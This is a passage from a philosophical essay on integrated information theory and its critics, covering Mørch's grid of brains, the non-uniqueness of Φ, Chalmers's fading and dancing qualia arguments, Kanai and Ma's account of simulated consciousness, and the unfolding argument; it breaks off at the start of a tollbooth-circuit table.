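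In *Causality and intrinsic information*, Tschoepke raises a related problem that a change of name wouldn't solve. He argues that resemblances have effects just as differences do, so an observer has to pick out the differences that count. For example, suppose the voltage in a circuit can be anywhere from 0 to 5 volts. Two engineers may get different transition probability matrices from the same hardware if one calls everything above 2.5 volts "on" and the other draws the line at 4 volts.

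According to IIT, the investigator doesn't get to choose the description, because only the one with the highest φ counts. This rule isn't quite enough to remove the choice, as the model built from units C and D shows. C keeps its state, and D flips whenever C is on. The same hardware can also be described by whether D is on and whether C and D differ. At each step, each of these two variables takes the other's previous value. Under version 4.0, this description raises the model's φ from zero to 2 ibits, the same as that of the swapping pair.

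If IIT simply chose the highest φ, the model would be a complex after all. IIT rules this out because units can't share parts, and both new variables involve D. So IIT's independence from observers depends both on there being a single highest φ and on facts about which parts of the hardware are separate things. The second condition seems easy to meet for two relays on a circuit board.

### Mørch's grid of brains

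IIT's reliance on a maximum also raises a difficulty about how consciousness depends on a system's surroundings. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, defines an intrinsic property as one that doesn't depend on anything outside its bearer, except as an effect depends on its cause. Consciousness can meet this definition even though poisonous gas can end it, because the gas does so only by damaging your brain. Your height is also intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is extrinsic, because you stop being the tallest when somebody taller walks in, even if nothing about you changes. Mørch argues that, under IIT, being conscious is more like being the tallest person in the room.

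Mørch imagines ten brains connected in a grid. Each brain has a far higher φ than the grid, so there are ten conscious subjects. (She uses the version 3.0 symbol, Φ, for the quantity written as φ in version 4.0.) As people add more brains, the grid's φ slowly rises while each brain's φ stays the same.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each brain has a φ of one million and the grid's φ is the square root of the number of brains. Ten brains give the grid a φ of about 3, and a trillion give it exactly one million. Connecting one more brain makes the grid's φ higher than any single brain's. Under the exclusion rule, every brain in the grid then immediately loses its separate experience, even though most are far from the new brain and haven't received any signal from it.

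An awkward consequence is that even a perfect physical copy of a conscious system might lack its experience, depending on what the copy was connected to. According to IIT, an exact physical duplicate of one of these brains, in the same state but outside the grid, would be conscious, while the brain in the grid would have no experience of its own.

Mørch also describes a more realistic case, in which surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of a brain. Some researchers think that two streams of consciousness result, and IIT explains this as one complex being replaced by two. If someone could repair the fibres, the two complexes would become one again. In principle, the repair could end both separate experiences without changing anything inside either half.

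### Possible replies to Mørch

Tononi told Mørch that if the connections in a grid are at all noisy, adding more elements eventually stops raising its φ. A real grid of brains might therefore never have a higher φ than a single brain. Mørch answered that a noiseless grid is still possible in principle, and that a real grid could have a higher φ than its elements if they were conscious but simpler than brains, with a lower φ. The 2026 revision of IIT rules out the noiseless grid as an example, because perfectly reliable units now give a φ of zero at their own grain, but it doesn't rule out the examples of the grid of simpler elements or the split brain.

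Another reply concerns what "intrinsic" means. In 2022, Mediano, Rosas and three colleagues called IIT's postulates logically inconsistent in *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, because intrinsicality requires an intrinsic property and exclusion requires comparisons with other systems. All five also co-wrote the 2026 review by Barrett and colleagues, which suggests a way to resolve the inconsistency. Intrinsicality may require only that consciousness not depend on an external observer's point of view. Consciousness could then still depend on external matter. Mørch likewise notes that IIT's axiom says experience exists *for itself*, which doesn't rule out its depending on other things.

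This reply removes the contradiction without bringing in an observer, since the brains lose their experiences whether or not anyone looks at the grid. But it means that we can't always tell whether a system is conscious by studying only that system.

Mørch herself thinks nearly every theory of consciousness has this problem. Global workspace theory, one of IIT's main rivals, says that consciousness requires a structure that makes information available to many processes across the brain. If you take one neuron away from such a structure, what remains is probably still a global workspace. Either your brain contains a crowd of overlapping conscious workspaces, or only the largest is conscious, which again makes consciousness depend on what lies outside the workspace. Mørch concludes that a theory has to give up one of three claims:

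- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems don't overlap.
- More fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

IIT could drop its exclusion rule and accept overlapping experiences, but Mørch suggests that its best option may be to give up the claim about constitution. For example, a maximum of φ could *cause* an experience without being identical to it, since intrinsic properties can have external causes. A drawback is that an experience outside the physical world might then have no effects on it. IIT would also have to replace its identity claim with a law of nature. The argument about perfect models would still hold if that law assigned a different experience to each cause-effect structure.

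Mørch adds that dropping exclusion wouldn't make IIT fully compatible with intrinsicality, because φ itself is extrinsic in a sense. A small change to the swapping pair shows how φ could depend on something outside the system. Suppose B copies A only while a third unit is on, and otherwise goes off. The third unit keeps its own state whatever A and B do. Under version 4.0, the pair's φ is 2 ibits while the third unit is on. If someone turns that unit off, the pair's φ falls to zero immediately, before A or B has changed, because A can no longer affect B. IIT treats the third unit as background, though one could argue that it is part of the connection from A to B. Either way, the pair's φ depends on its physical circumstances and not on anyone's interpretation of them.

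### Cerullo on ruling things out

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, questions why information should matter to consciousness at all. He uses "information exclusion" to mean the principle that a system's level of consciousness depends on how many possibilities it rules out. (This is different from IIT's exclusion rule.) Tononi had compared a photodiode and a person facing the same dark room. The photodiode rules out only light, while the person also rules out everything else she could have seen, including blue elephants. Tononi thought this explained why her experience is so much richer.

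Cerullo doesn't share this intuition. He says that brains distinguish among many states because their role is to represent information, so it's unsurprising that conscious brains do this. In version 3.0 of the theory, the principle became part of an axiom that said an experience is what it is *by* differing from an immense number of others. Cerullo accepts that each experience differs from others, but he denies that introspection reveals the rest of the axiom.

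His complaint about the axiom is somewhat weaker now, because the version 4.0 axiom says only that an experience is specific, "this one". But the mathematics still uses alternatives when it compares a system's next state with chance, and they matter even more in the 2026 revision. IIT's proponents now have to defend the use of alternatives as a good explanation of experience, because the axiom no longer mentions them.

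Cerullo doubts that the evidence favours IIT's explanation. To make the point, he invented a deliberately trivial rival, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, which bases consciousness on information travelling around feedback loops. Its measure, Omicron, is the circulation in the whole system minus the circulation remaining in a minimal partition. Cerullo's theory gives the same results as IIT for split brains and the cerebellum.

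The rival is less trivial than Cerullo suggests, because Omicron is closely related to φ. Both compare a whole system with its parts. But he is right that these results can't show that IIT has found the correct quantity. They also don't show that the correct quantity needs an observer, since signals can travel around a loop without one.

### Eighty-three values for two gates

If φ and Φ are properties of a system itself, their values shouldn't depend on who calculates them. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, say that for IIT to be plausible, its axioms should allow only one formula for Φ, and that formula should always be well-defined. They describe three ways Φ fails to meet these standards.

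Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, found that version 3.0 of the theory can fail to give a system a single value of Φ. In a calculation first released in 2021, they joined an AND gate, which comes on only if both its inputs are on, to an OR gate, which comes on if at least one input is on. Each gate received input from itself and the other, and both were off. This system had 83 different values of Φ, all equally valid under the definition. One was zero and others were above zero, so version 3.0 didn't determine whether the pair was conscious.

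Ties cause the trouble. For each subset of a system, version 3.0 selects the set of units whose past the subset constrains most irreducibly. For the AND gate, the candidates are the AND gate itself, the OR gate, and both together, and all three score 1/6. The tie matters because version 3.0 uses the chosen candidate's probabilities as well as its score, and measures how far those probabilities are from chance.

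Hanson and Walker illustrate this with a simplified structure that contains only what the AND gate specifies. If they choose both gates as its cause and its effect, the distances from chance are 1/3 and 1/2, and Φ is (1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36. If they choose the AND gate alone for both, the distances are 1/6 and 1/4, and Φ is 5/72, which is half as large.

Of the ten published systems they checked next, only the swapping pair had a single value of Φ. A three-unit model of the yeast cell cycle had 244 values between 0 and 0.83, although the published value was 0.09. The standard software for calculating Φ picks the largest tied candidate, and if several are the same size, it takes the one it evaluates first. The published results therefore depended partly on the order in which the software evaluated the candidates.

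Researchers had proposed four ways to deal with tied candidates, and Hanson and Walker found problems with all of them:

| Proposed rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Choose the largest set of units | Tied sets can be the same size |
| Choose the smallest set of units | Tied sets can be the same size |
| Add up the scores and ignore the probabilities | This discards what version 3.0 used to describe the quality of an experience |
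| Choose none of them | The AND and OR gates get a Φ of zero, though each combines two inputs |

Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more of a problem as systems grow, but their argument contains a mistake. They say there are at most n² ways to distribute n equal units of probability among n states. With four states, that would be 16 ways, but there are 35. So it remains unclear how common ties would be in something as large as a brain. Mediano and colleagues think ties may be unlikely in practice, but still see them as a problem for a theory that is supposed to be fundamental.

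Version 4.0 changed the steps that produced the 83 values. A system's φ no longer depends on first choosing a cause and an effect for each subset, and Φ is no longer a distance between structures. Marshall and colleagues say the main goal of version 4.0 was to strengthen the link between the axioms, the postulates and the mathematics.

The new formulas give a φ of zero for Hanson and Walker's two gates. While the AND gate is off, it stays off whatever the OR gate does, so cutting the connection from the OR gate to the AND gate changes nothing. Hanson and Walker would probably dislike this answer, since they consider the pair clearly integrated, but the formulas do give only one value.

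Ties can still occur in version 4.0, and how to treat them remains open. If two candidates for a subset's cause have the same φ, the choice between them can affect which causes overlap, and so change Φ.

### Units and perturbations

The investigator also has to decide what to perturb and how. Barrett and colleagues point out that the formulas need the probability of the next state given only the present one. Suppose a unit always stays on for two steps and then goes off. An investigator who knows only that it is on can't tell whether it will go off next. She could treat the two possibilities as equally likely, but Barrett and colleagues report that weighting all possible histories equally doesn't always give a stable answer. They say brains have this kind of memory at the levels of detail researchers usually model.

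Equal weighting is also ambiguous for anything that varies continuously. Suppose an electric current can have any strength from 0 to 1. If an investigator gives equal weight to every strength, half the weight falls below 0.5. But she could also describe the current by its square, which is proportional to its power. If she gives equal weight to every value of the square, half the weight falls below a strength of about 0.71.

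IIT avoids relying on an investigator's choice by dividing a continuous quantity into discrete states and using the division with the highest φ. However, Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether IIT's quantities stay finite as the divisions become finer. If φ grew without limit, there would be no highest value, and the investigator would have to decide where to stop dividing. Barrett and colleagues also note that the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields, so physics may not provide ready-made units for IIT to use at the most basic level.

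In answer to a different critic, Mørch observes that having several candidate definitions of Φ shows only that we don't know which is right. That is a good reply to the complaint that IIT's formula keeps changing, but it wouldn't help if applying the final formula still required the investigator to make a choice that nothing in the system could settle.

### Structure without experience

Searle ended his reply to Koch and Tononi with an objection that doesn't depend on whether information is observer-relative. He asked why a system that has integrated information should feel anything, even if they could define it in purely physical terms.

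Mindt (2017), in *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory*, makes a similar objection using an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. Physical descriptions cover how things are arranged and how they change. From these facts we can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics, and how an experience feels doesn't seem to be one of them. Mindt argues that information in IIT consists only of structure and dynamics, so it leaves out experience too.

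His description fits the formulas, since nothing in the swapping pair's 2 ibits explains why being the pair should feel like anything.

IIT's proponents can reply that they never tried to deduce experience from structure, because their theory starts from experience. The identity claim is then a proposal that we can judge by how well the structures match experiences.

The best matches so far concern space and time. In a grid of units, only connected patches contribute to the cause-effect structure as wholes, and they overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can distinguish in her visual field. IIT accounts for the flow of time in a similar way, using a chain of units connected in one direction. These are the easiest cases for IIT because position and order are already structural. Mindt's objection is harder to answer for the redness of red, and Barrett and colleagues describe the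 work on colour as still in progress.

Russellian panpsychists accept that physics describes only structure and add that consciousness is what *has* that structure. Mørch argues in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* that this view is incompatible with IIT as it stands, and one of her two solutions would change the exclusion postulate. Mindt's objection doesn't help computational functionalists, since he thinks it applies to any theory that explains consciousness in terms of information.

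### Which objections threaten the distinction

Searle's objection would remove the distinction between information about a system and information of it, because on his view both kinds of information need a user. But causes and effects don't need one. Tschoepke's objection would also remove the distinction if nothing in the hardware determined which units and states to use. For two relays, their physical separateness largely settles this. For a brain, whose parts have smaller parts of their own, IIT relies on a highest φ that nobody has shown to exist.

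The 83 values and the remaining ties are problems only for how IIT measures the information of a system. An investigator can discover that C affects D but not the reverse by changing each unit and watching the other, without calculating φ or breaking any ties. Mørch's objection is also compatible with the distinction between information about a system and information of a system, although it implies that a system's consciousness depends partly on what the system is connected to.

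Cerullo and Mindt could accept the whole distinction, because they doubt that a system's intrinsic information amounts to experience. If they are right, a perfect model can still differ from the system it models in its causes and effects, but IIT gives no reason to conclude that the two differ in experience.

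## The functionalist reply that a running simulation has causal organization of its own

A functionalist can accept that a computer's causes and effects exist whether or not anyone interprets them, and use this against IIT. A computer that simulates a brain goes through a physical process, unlike a written description of one. In the computer that simulates PQRS, changing register P′ has the same effect on the other three registers eight updates later as changing P has on Q, R and S one step later. The functionalist says that this causal organization belongs to the machine itself, and that experience may depend on such organization.

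### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

A common answer, which goes back to Searle, is that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Tononi and Koch make the same point with a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

But some things survive being simulated. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a program that imitates the logic gates of a desktop calculator. If you type 2 + 2, it answers 4, and it has really added the numbers. Similarly, digital currency is real currency, although a digital tikka masala is not a real one. They argue that a simulation keeps a thing's abstract relations but not its material. A storm consists of moving air and water, so a simulation doesn't preserve it, but it does preserve calculation, which consists of abstract relations. We therefore can't conclude anything about experience from the saying about storms until we know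 whether experience is more like a storm or a calculation.

According to IIT, an experience is a pattern of influence that many materials could have, which makes it more like arithmetic than like a storm. But a simulation can still fail to reproduce that pattern. The model built from units C and D returns to its starting state after two steps, as the swapping pair does, but it lacks the pair's mutual influence because D never acts on C. The calculator example shows that a simulated mind could be a real one. To show that it would be, a functionalist needs an argument about experience in particular.

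### Fading and dancing qualia

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He argues that any two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences when they are in corresponding states, a principle he calls organizational invariance. A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state depends on the current states of all the components and on outside inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation. Chalmers assumes that describing a brain neuron by neuron is enough.

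His first argument concerns "fading qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). He starts by supposing that he is wrong, and that a silicon copy of you with your functional organization would have no experience.

1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. She goes on to the neighbouring neurons and connects the chips directly to one another, until your whole brain is silicon.
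3. Your functional organization stays the same throughout, so you go on behaving as you would have done anyway.
4. Your experience is rich at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
5. If it vanishes, one neuron, or even a few molecules within it, can switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this bizarre, since no known fundamental law contains such a jump.
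6. If it fades, there is someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees a tepid pink where you would see bright red. Joe still says, and judges, that he sees bright red.

If Joe's experience had faded, he would be conscious, rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the silicon copy is conscious too.

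Searle imagined the middle of the series differently. In his version, you would realise you were going blind, try to say so, and hear your own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in your brain could produce this horror. Your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in an untouched brain, and nobody thinks the chips are producing a horror of their own.

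The fading argument doesn't rule out a silicon copy that sees blue where you see red, since such a copy could still be right about how vivid and varied its experiences are. Chalmers's second argument, "dancing qualia", deals with this case. He compares versions of your brain that are 10 percent silicon, 20 percent silicon, and so on. Ten steps from red to blue can't all be too small to notice, so two neighbouring versions must have noticeably different experiences. He then takes the first of those two, installs the silicon circuit that distinguishes the second as a backup, and adds a switch between the backup and the neurons that do the same job. Flipping the switch changes the apple on your desk from red to blue for you, and flipping it back makes it red again. But your functional organization is the same in both positions, so you notice nothing, even if you are staring at the apple.

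Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe. He adds that if experience could change while functional organization stayed the same, your own experience might be changing all the time, because the molecules in your neurons are.

Chalmers offers both arguments as reasons to find the alternatives implausible, and he accepts that they leave loopholes. One is that simulations are often slow, and a surgeon can't swap in a circuit that runs much more slowly than the rest of the brain. He answers by imagining the same experiment on a slowed-down brain.

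Other philosophers think that the arguments fail. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) claims that the second argument has a gap nobody can close. One possible gap involves memory. To notice that the apple has changed, you have to compare it with how it looked a moment ago, and a circuit that changes how red things look might also change how you remember them. Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* resists the first argument partly by assuming that consciousness is associated with vagueness. IIT seems unable to make that assumption, because its exclusion axiom makes every experience definite.

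### Uploading a brain one neuron at a time

IIT can accept much of Chalmers's story as he tells it. His chips act on one another directly, as the neurons did, so under version 4.0 the silicon brain could have your experience. (Under the 2026 revision, very reliable chips would leave the brain with almost no φ at the level of the chips, so IIT would have trouble with this case as well.)

Chalmers also extends the argument to cases where the wiring changes. He imagines tiny people who replace the neurons one by one and then take on one another's tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. This arrangement closely resembles a computer with one processor and a memory. Chalmers says the experience survives if the causal organization does. IIT's proponents would answer that the experience doesn't survive, because the neurons' states now affect one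 another only through the one person who reads and updates the records.

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan describes a gradual replacement of neurons that also changes the brain's wiring. Tiny machines in the brain send a neuron's input signals to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. Once the computer simulates two connected neurons, it simulates their connection too. By the end, none of the brain's physical feedback loops remain. Shanahan says IIT implies that consciousness would fade gradually, since the brain's Φ would fall as the computer took over.

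The fading may not be gradual. Under the exclusion rule, a small change can make a different set of units the one with the highest φ, just as one extra brain in Mørch's grid ends every separate experience in it. IIT may therefore predict sudden losses of experience, but it can explain them without a jump in the underlying quantities, because the φ of every set can change smoothly until one set overtakes another. That partly answers Chalmers's complaint about arbitrary jumps, though it is still strange that moving one neuron to a computer could have such an effect.

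Whether the loss is sudden or gradual, IIT has to accept that there could be people like Joe. Suppose the computer has replaced the neurons that let you experience colour, and the rest of your brain still forms a complex. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so you still say that the uniforms are bright red. But according to IIT, the part of the structure that was your experience of red is gone. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), which credits Cerullo with turning Chalmers's arguments against IIT, calls this problem a radical dissociation between experience and cognition.

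Tononi and Koch answer that the computer would break up into many small complexes, whatever the uploaded person said. In *Consciousness*, they also warn that behaviour can mislead, since people sometimes walk and talk in their sleep when it is doubtful that they experience anything. The sleepwalker is a weak example here because her brain, unlike Joe's, also functions differently from a waking one.

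IIT's defenders have a better reply, which is that Chalmers's evidence is too limited. He relies on the fact that rational, attentive people usually judge their own experiences correctly. But all the evidence for this comes from ordinary brains, in which functional organization and physical wiring have never varied separately, so we can't use it to determine which of them keeps our judgements accurate. This weakens Chalmers's case against Joe, although Joe remains just as hard to believe in.

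Shanahan then imagines uploading Tononi without his knowledge, torturing the digital version, and switching his biological neurons back on with the memories included. If IIT is right, nobody felt any pain, but the restored Tononi would remember agony. Shanahan would then offer him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before the switch back. Someone who really believed IIT should accept without hesitation, but Shanahan bets that nobody would.

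He is probably right, but refusing the money is sensible for anyone who has the slightest doubt about IIT. A 5 percent chance of real torture is a good reason to turn down $10,000. The refusal shows that people aren't certain of the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Shanahan doesn't claim to have established functionalism.

### Simulating, implementing, realizing and duplicating

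The replacement arguments assume that we know when two systems have the same organization. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to define this precisely. They distinguish four relations that a machine can have to its target system:

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as representing the target's states |
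| Implementation | The machine's physical states correspond to the states of a computation and follow one another as the computation requires, for every input and disturbance it covers |
| Intrinsic realization | The machine implements the computation, and the states in the correspondence are real distinctions in the machine, which affect how it responds to disturbances |
| Duplication | The machine also has the target's physical make-up |

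Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends on intrinsic realization, which requires more than external simulation but less than duplication. One machine can stand in several of these relations at once, so calling a computer a simulation doesn't show that it is only a simulation.

Kanai and Ma require more than implementation because of an old objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. With clever enough labels, one can match the successive states of a rock to the steps of almost any computation. Kanai and Ma therefore require that physical processes within the system carry it from one labelled state to the next, that the present state and input determine the next state, and that disturbing the system changes its later states in a regular way. If someone kicks the rock, its later states won't match the computation assigned to it.

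### Three machines with the same output

Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a system of two on/off variables, x and y, and an on/off input. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y takes x's previous value if the input is off or the opposite of that value if it is on. An outsider sees only x. When the input is always off, this system is the swapping pair.

Three machines can produce the same output. The recurrent machine has one register for x and one for y, and overwrites both at every step. The unfolded machine has a separate component for each variable at each step (x₀ and y₀, then x₁ and y₁, and so on), and each component is set once and never overwritten. It works for any input no longer than its row of components. The third machine is a table that stores the right output for every possible history of inputs. (Kanai and Ma also mention a device that replays one recorded run, which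 gives wrong answers as soon as the input differs from the recording.)

An experimenter can't distinguish the three machines by observing their outputs, and critics of IIT have used this to argue that nobody could test the theory. But she can distinguish them by intervening on their parts. Suppose she holds y off. In the recurrent machine, she has to hold only one register off, and x stays off from the next step onward, whatever the input. In the unfolded machine, switching off y₁ turns off x₂, but y₂ depends on x₁ and the input, so x₃ can still come on. To keep x off, she would have to hold off every y in the row. The table has no y, unless its hardware happens to include a part that plays that role. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the recurrent machine has the same internal structure as the original.

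This brings their functionalism much closer to IIT than traditional functionalism is. They can agree with Tononi that a lookup table may lack the experience of the system whose behaviour it reproduces. If the lasting y register matters for experience, their definition can capture the difference, though they don't claim that it matters.

The result depends on counting "hold down one register" as a single intervention and "hold down the whole row" as many interventions. If holding down the row also counted as one, it would match the intervention on the register, and this difference between the two machines would disappear. So Kanai and Ma, like IIT's proponents, rely on facts about which parts of a machine are single things.

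### A theorem that is true almost by definition

Kanai and Ma's main theorem gives two conditions under which a machine and a brain share a property of consciousness. The property must depend only on a system's intrinsic causal-computational organization, meaning the states, transitions and responses to intervention that pass Kanai and Ma's tests. The machine must also realize the same organization as the brain. If both conditions hold, a simulation could be conscious without any neurons.

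The proof takes only a few lines. If consciousness depends only on this organization, and two systems have the same organization, they do not differ in consciousness. Kanai and Ma say that the theorem follows "almost immediately from the definitions", and that this is deliberate. The difficult questions are whether consciousness does depend only on this organization and what counts as having the same organization. They present the result as a clearer way to put the question about simulations, and they don't claim that any existing computer meets the conditions.

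Exact sameness is too much to ask of noisy brains, so a second theorem covers approximate copies. If a small difference in organization can produce only a small difference in experience, then a close enough copy has nearly the same experience. This proof is also immediate. (Their formal definitions cover deterministic systems with finitely many states, and they leave the extension to random ones for later.)

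IIT conflicts with the assumptions of both theorems. A brain inside Mørch's grid and its exact duplicate outside have the same internal organization, but according to IIT only the duplicate has an experience of its own. Kanai and Ma could answer that the copy must then also reproduce the organization of the brain's surroundings, since they allow the target to extend beyond the brain. The second theorem's assumption is harder to defend, because if one more connection can end an experience, a copy can be as close as you like to the original and still differ completely in experience.

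### Which units, and how many grains

Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that the organization relevant to consciousness must belong to the system itself, but they disagree with it about how to find that organization, starting with what counts as a unit. In their view, someone who classifies a machine as a digital computer and then analyses its hardware elements has already taken an outsider's point of view. A genuine unit might instead be a combination of hardware elements.

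For example, the model built from C and D has the same organization as the swapping pair if its real units are "whether D is on" and "whether C and D differ". IIT doesn't allow these units because both involve D.

IIT's rule has some merit. In the model, "D is on" stands for "A is on", but an experimenter has to flip both C and D to change the simulated A without changing the simulated B. This suggests that the simulated A isn't a separate thing. A functionalist could answer that a neuron is also made of many smaller parts, and that changing its state means moving many ions. But those ions belong to one neuron, whereas D would belong to two units at once.

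Kanai and Ma's complaint about hardware is also not entirely fair to IIT, since Findlay and colleagues looked for larger units in their computer that simulates PQRS. They found none that matched the simulated network because the computer's four registers affect one another through shared circuitry.

It is unclear whether that computer would pass Kanai and Ma's own test. At intervals of eight updates, its four registers have exactly the organization of PQRS. But an experimenter could also stop the clock or rewrite the stored table, and neither intervention corresponds to a change in the state of P, Q, R or S. Kanai and Ma require a one-to-one match between the "admissible" interventions on the two systems. A functionalist therefore has to explain why interfering with the clock or the table is inadmissible, and the explanation can't be that it would spoil the match. Kanai and Ma say only that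 an ordinary computer may or may not qualify.

The second disagreement is about exclusion, which in IIT allows only one grain of a system to be conscious. Kanai and Ma leave open that several might be. In that case, a simulated brain could have an experience at its own coarse grain, whatever the transistors were doing. They say that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether exclusion is true, but this overstates the importance of exclusion in the case of PQRS. Even if IIT allowed several conscious grains, the four registers would still have to qualify as units, and the rule against sharing parts would disqualify them.

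Giving up exclusion would also mean that your neurons might support one experience and larger clusters of the same neurons another. As Barrett and colleagues note, introspection can't rule this out, so neither side can use it to settle the matter.

A functionalist can accept that integration matters. Chandaria and colleagues sketch a computational version of IIT, in which Φ measures the integration of the abstract machine a program sets up (its "virtual causal topology") rather than that of the transistors. On this version, a simulation of PQRS would presumably have as much Φ as PQRS itself. Proponents of the two versions could agree on every fact about the computer and still disagree about what it experiences.

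To win the argument, functionalists need a rule for choosing the grain and the interventions. Under that rule, the simulated network must count as real and the labelled rock as a mere interpretation, and the rule can't depend on our opinions about which of them is conscious. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the grain, and that IIT has made more progress because it offers a procedure for working out a system's structure.

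Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies experience to a simulation must name the structure it lacks and explain why experience requires that structure. IIT names the structure in great detail. To explain why experience requires it, IIT's proponents have to show why it matters that P′ affects Q′ through shared circuitry, when the effect is the same as that of P on Q. They answer that the axioms lead to rules about units and grain. But the step from axioms to postulates is only an inference to a good explanation, so a functionalist can reject those rules without contradicting anything she knows about her own experience.

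### Seth's biological objection

Seth also doubts that a simulation could be conscious, but for different reasons. In *The illusion of conscious AI*, he argues that the brain isn't a computer. Computers have a clean division between software and hardware, but brains don't, and even a single neuron is an enormously complex biological factory. He suggests that consciousness may come from our nature as living creatures rather than from information processing. Chandaria and colleagues classify views like this as biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on details of the living material.

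The view that consciousness requires life conflicts with IIT in some important cases. It implies that neither a silicon brain nor a memory cell has any experience. Under IIT 4.0, a silicon brain with the right wiring could have your experience, and an isolated memory cell that keeps its own state has a tiny experience.

Biological naturalists can also reject the first step of the replacement argument. If part of what a neuron does is keep itself alive, and experience depends on that, a chip that only passes on the right signals isn't a full replacement. Chalmers considers a similar objection, that no chip could do even a neuron's local job. He replies that a silicon copy with the same functional organization would then be impossible, so his principle of organizational invariance wouldn't apply to silicon. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still agree with Seth.

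Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists to say what metabolism or living membranes contribute to experience. If another material can make the same contribution, the difference in material doesn't matter, and if none can, they agree that the simulation fails. Seth hasn't fully answered this, and he presents the link with life as a possibility he is exploring. He also says we can't rule out conscious machines, and that brain-like "neuromorphic" hardware might change how likely they are.

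In 2026 Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and Tononi published a joint comment in Nature. Science and Culture's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?* (2026), an approving commentary that quotes it at length, reports that they consider consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in today's digital, silicon-based systems. IIT and biological naturalism both support that conclusion. They could lead to different conclusions about a neuromorphic chip that copied a brain's wiring, since it might satisfy IIT's postulates without being alive.

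## Whether any experiment could tell a system from its functional equivalent

If a perfect model of your brain controlled a suitable body, it would flinch when you would, describe pain as you would and press the same buttons in a psychologist's experiment, so no test of behavior could distinguish the two of you. Yet if the model ran on an ordinary computer, IIT implies that it would not have your experience. Critics have used cases like this to argue that IIT is either false or outside science.

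### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known version. It challenges any theory that says consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. Such theories include IIT and recurrent processing theory, which holds that you consciously see something only when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones.

Both theories imply that a purely feedforward network is not conscious. In such a network, no signal returns to a unit that helped produce it, and under IIT its φ is zero.

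But a feedforward network can do a recurrent network's job for a limited time. A recurrent network remembers earlier inputs by letting signals circulate. To unfold it, an engineer replaces the loops with chains of extra units that pass old states along, much as in Kanai and Ma's unfolded machine. IIT's own proponents published an example. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which introduced IIT 3.0, pairs a recurrent complex with a feedforward network, termed a "zombie" system, that gives the same outputs over at least four time steps. The test covers 9⁴, or 6,561, input states.

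The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in consciousness research are based on what subjects report.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

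Suppose that a recurrent network and its unfolded twin both report seeing a face. If a supporter of IIT believes the twin's report, she must conclude that the theory is false, because it implies that the twin sees nothing. If she rejects the report, Doerig and colleagues object that she has no evidence for doing so, since the twin passes every test that the original passes. They consider her position circular, because her only reason for treating the two networks differently is IIT itself. Supporters of recurrent processing theory, or of another version of φ, could dismiss inconvenient reports in the same way, and no experiment would decide between the theories.

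Doerig and colleagues also imagine replacing the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant, an operation much like the one in Chalmers's argument. The patient still says that the rain is music to her ears.

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose we insert a device with very high φ, such as one of Aaronson's, into a feedforward network that reports seeing a cat, and follow the device with a network that exactly undoes its effect on the signal. The outputs stay the same, but IIT now implies that there is a rich experience inside. If the device had the structure that IIT identifies with the smell of ham, then according to IIT the machine would smell ham while reporting that it sees a cat.

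In experiments on people, practical stand-ins for φ are higher in waking than in coma or deep sleep. Doerig and colleagues offer another explanation. Feedforward networks often need many more neurons than recurrent ones, and a brain has to fit inside a skull, so brains are recurrent whether or not recurrence matters for experience.

The second premise holds only within limits. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unfolding a network the size of a human brain, even for hundreds of milliseconds, may take "supra-astronomical" resources. The original and unfolded networks also match only if they start from the same initial conditions, and they tend to diverge if someone intervenes on them. However, critics of IIT don't need unfolded networks to make their argument. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger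 and Doerig (2022) use the example of a robot controlled by a computer simulation that perfectly models a real brain.

### Two tollbooths

In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) built an example in which the functional equivalent is no larger than the original system. They designed two circuits for an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Both circuits count the quarters with three bits, but in different codes.

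| Quarters inserted | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
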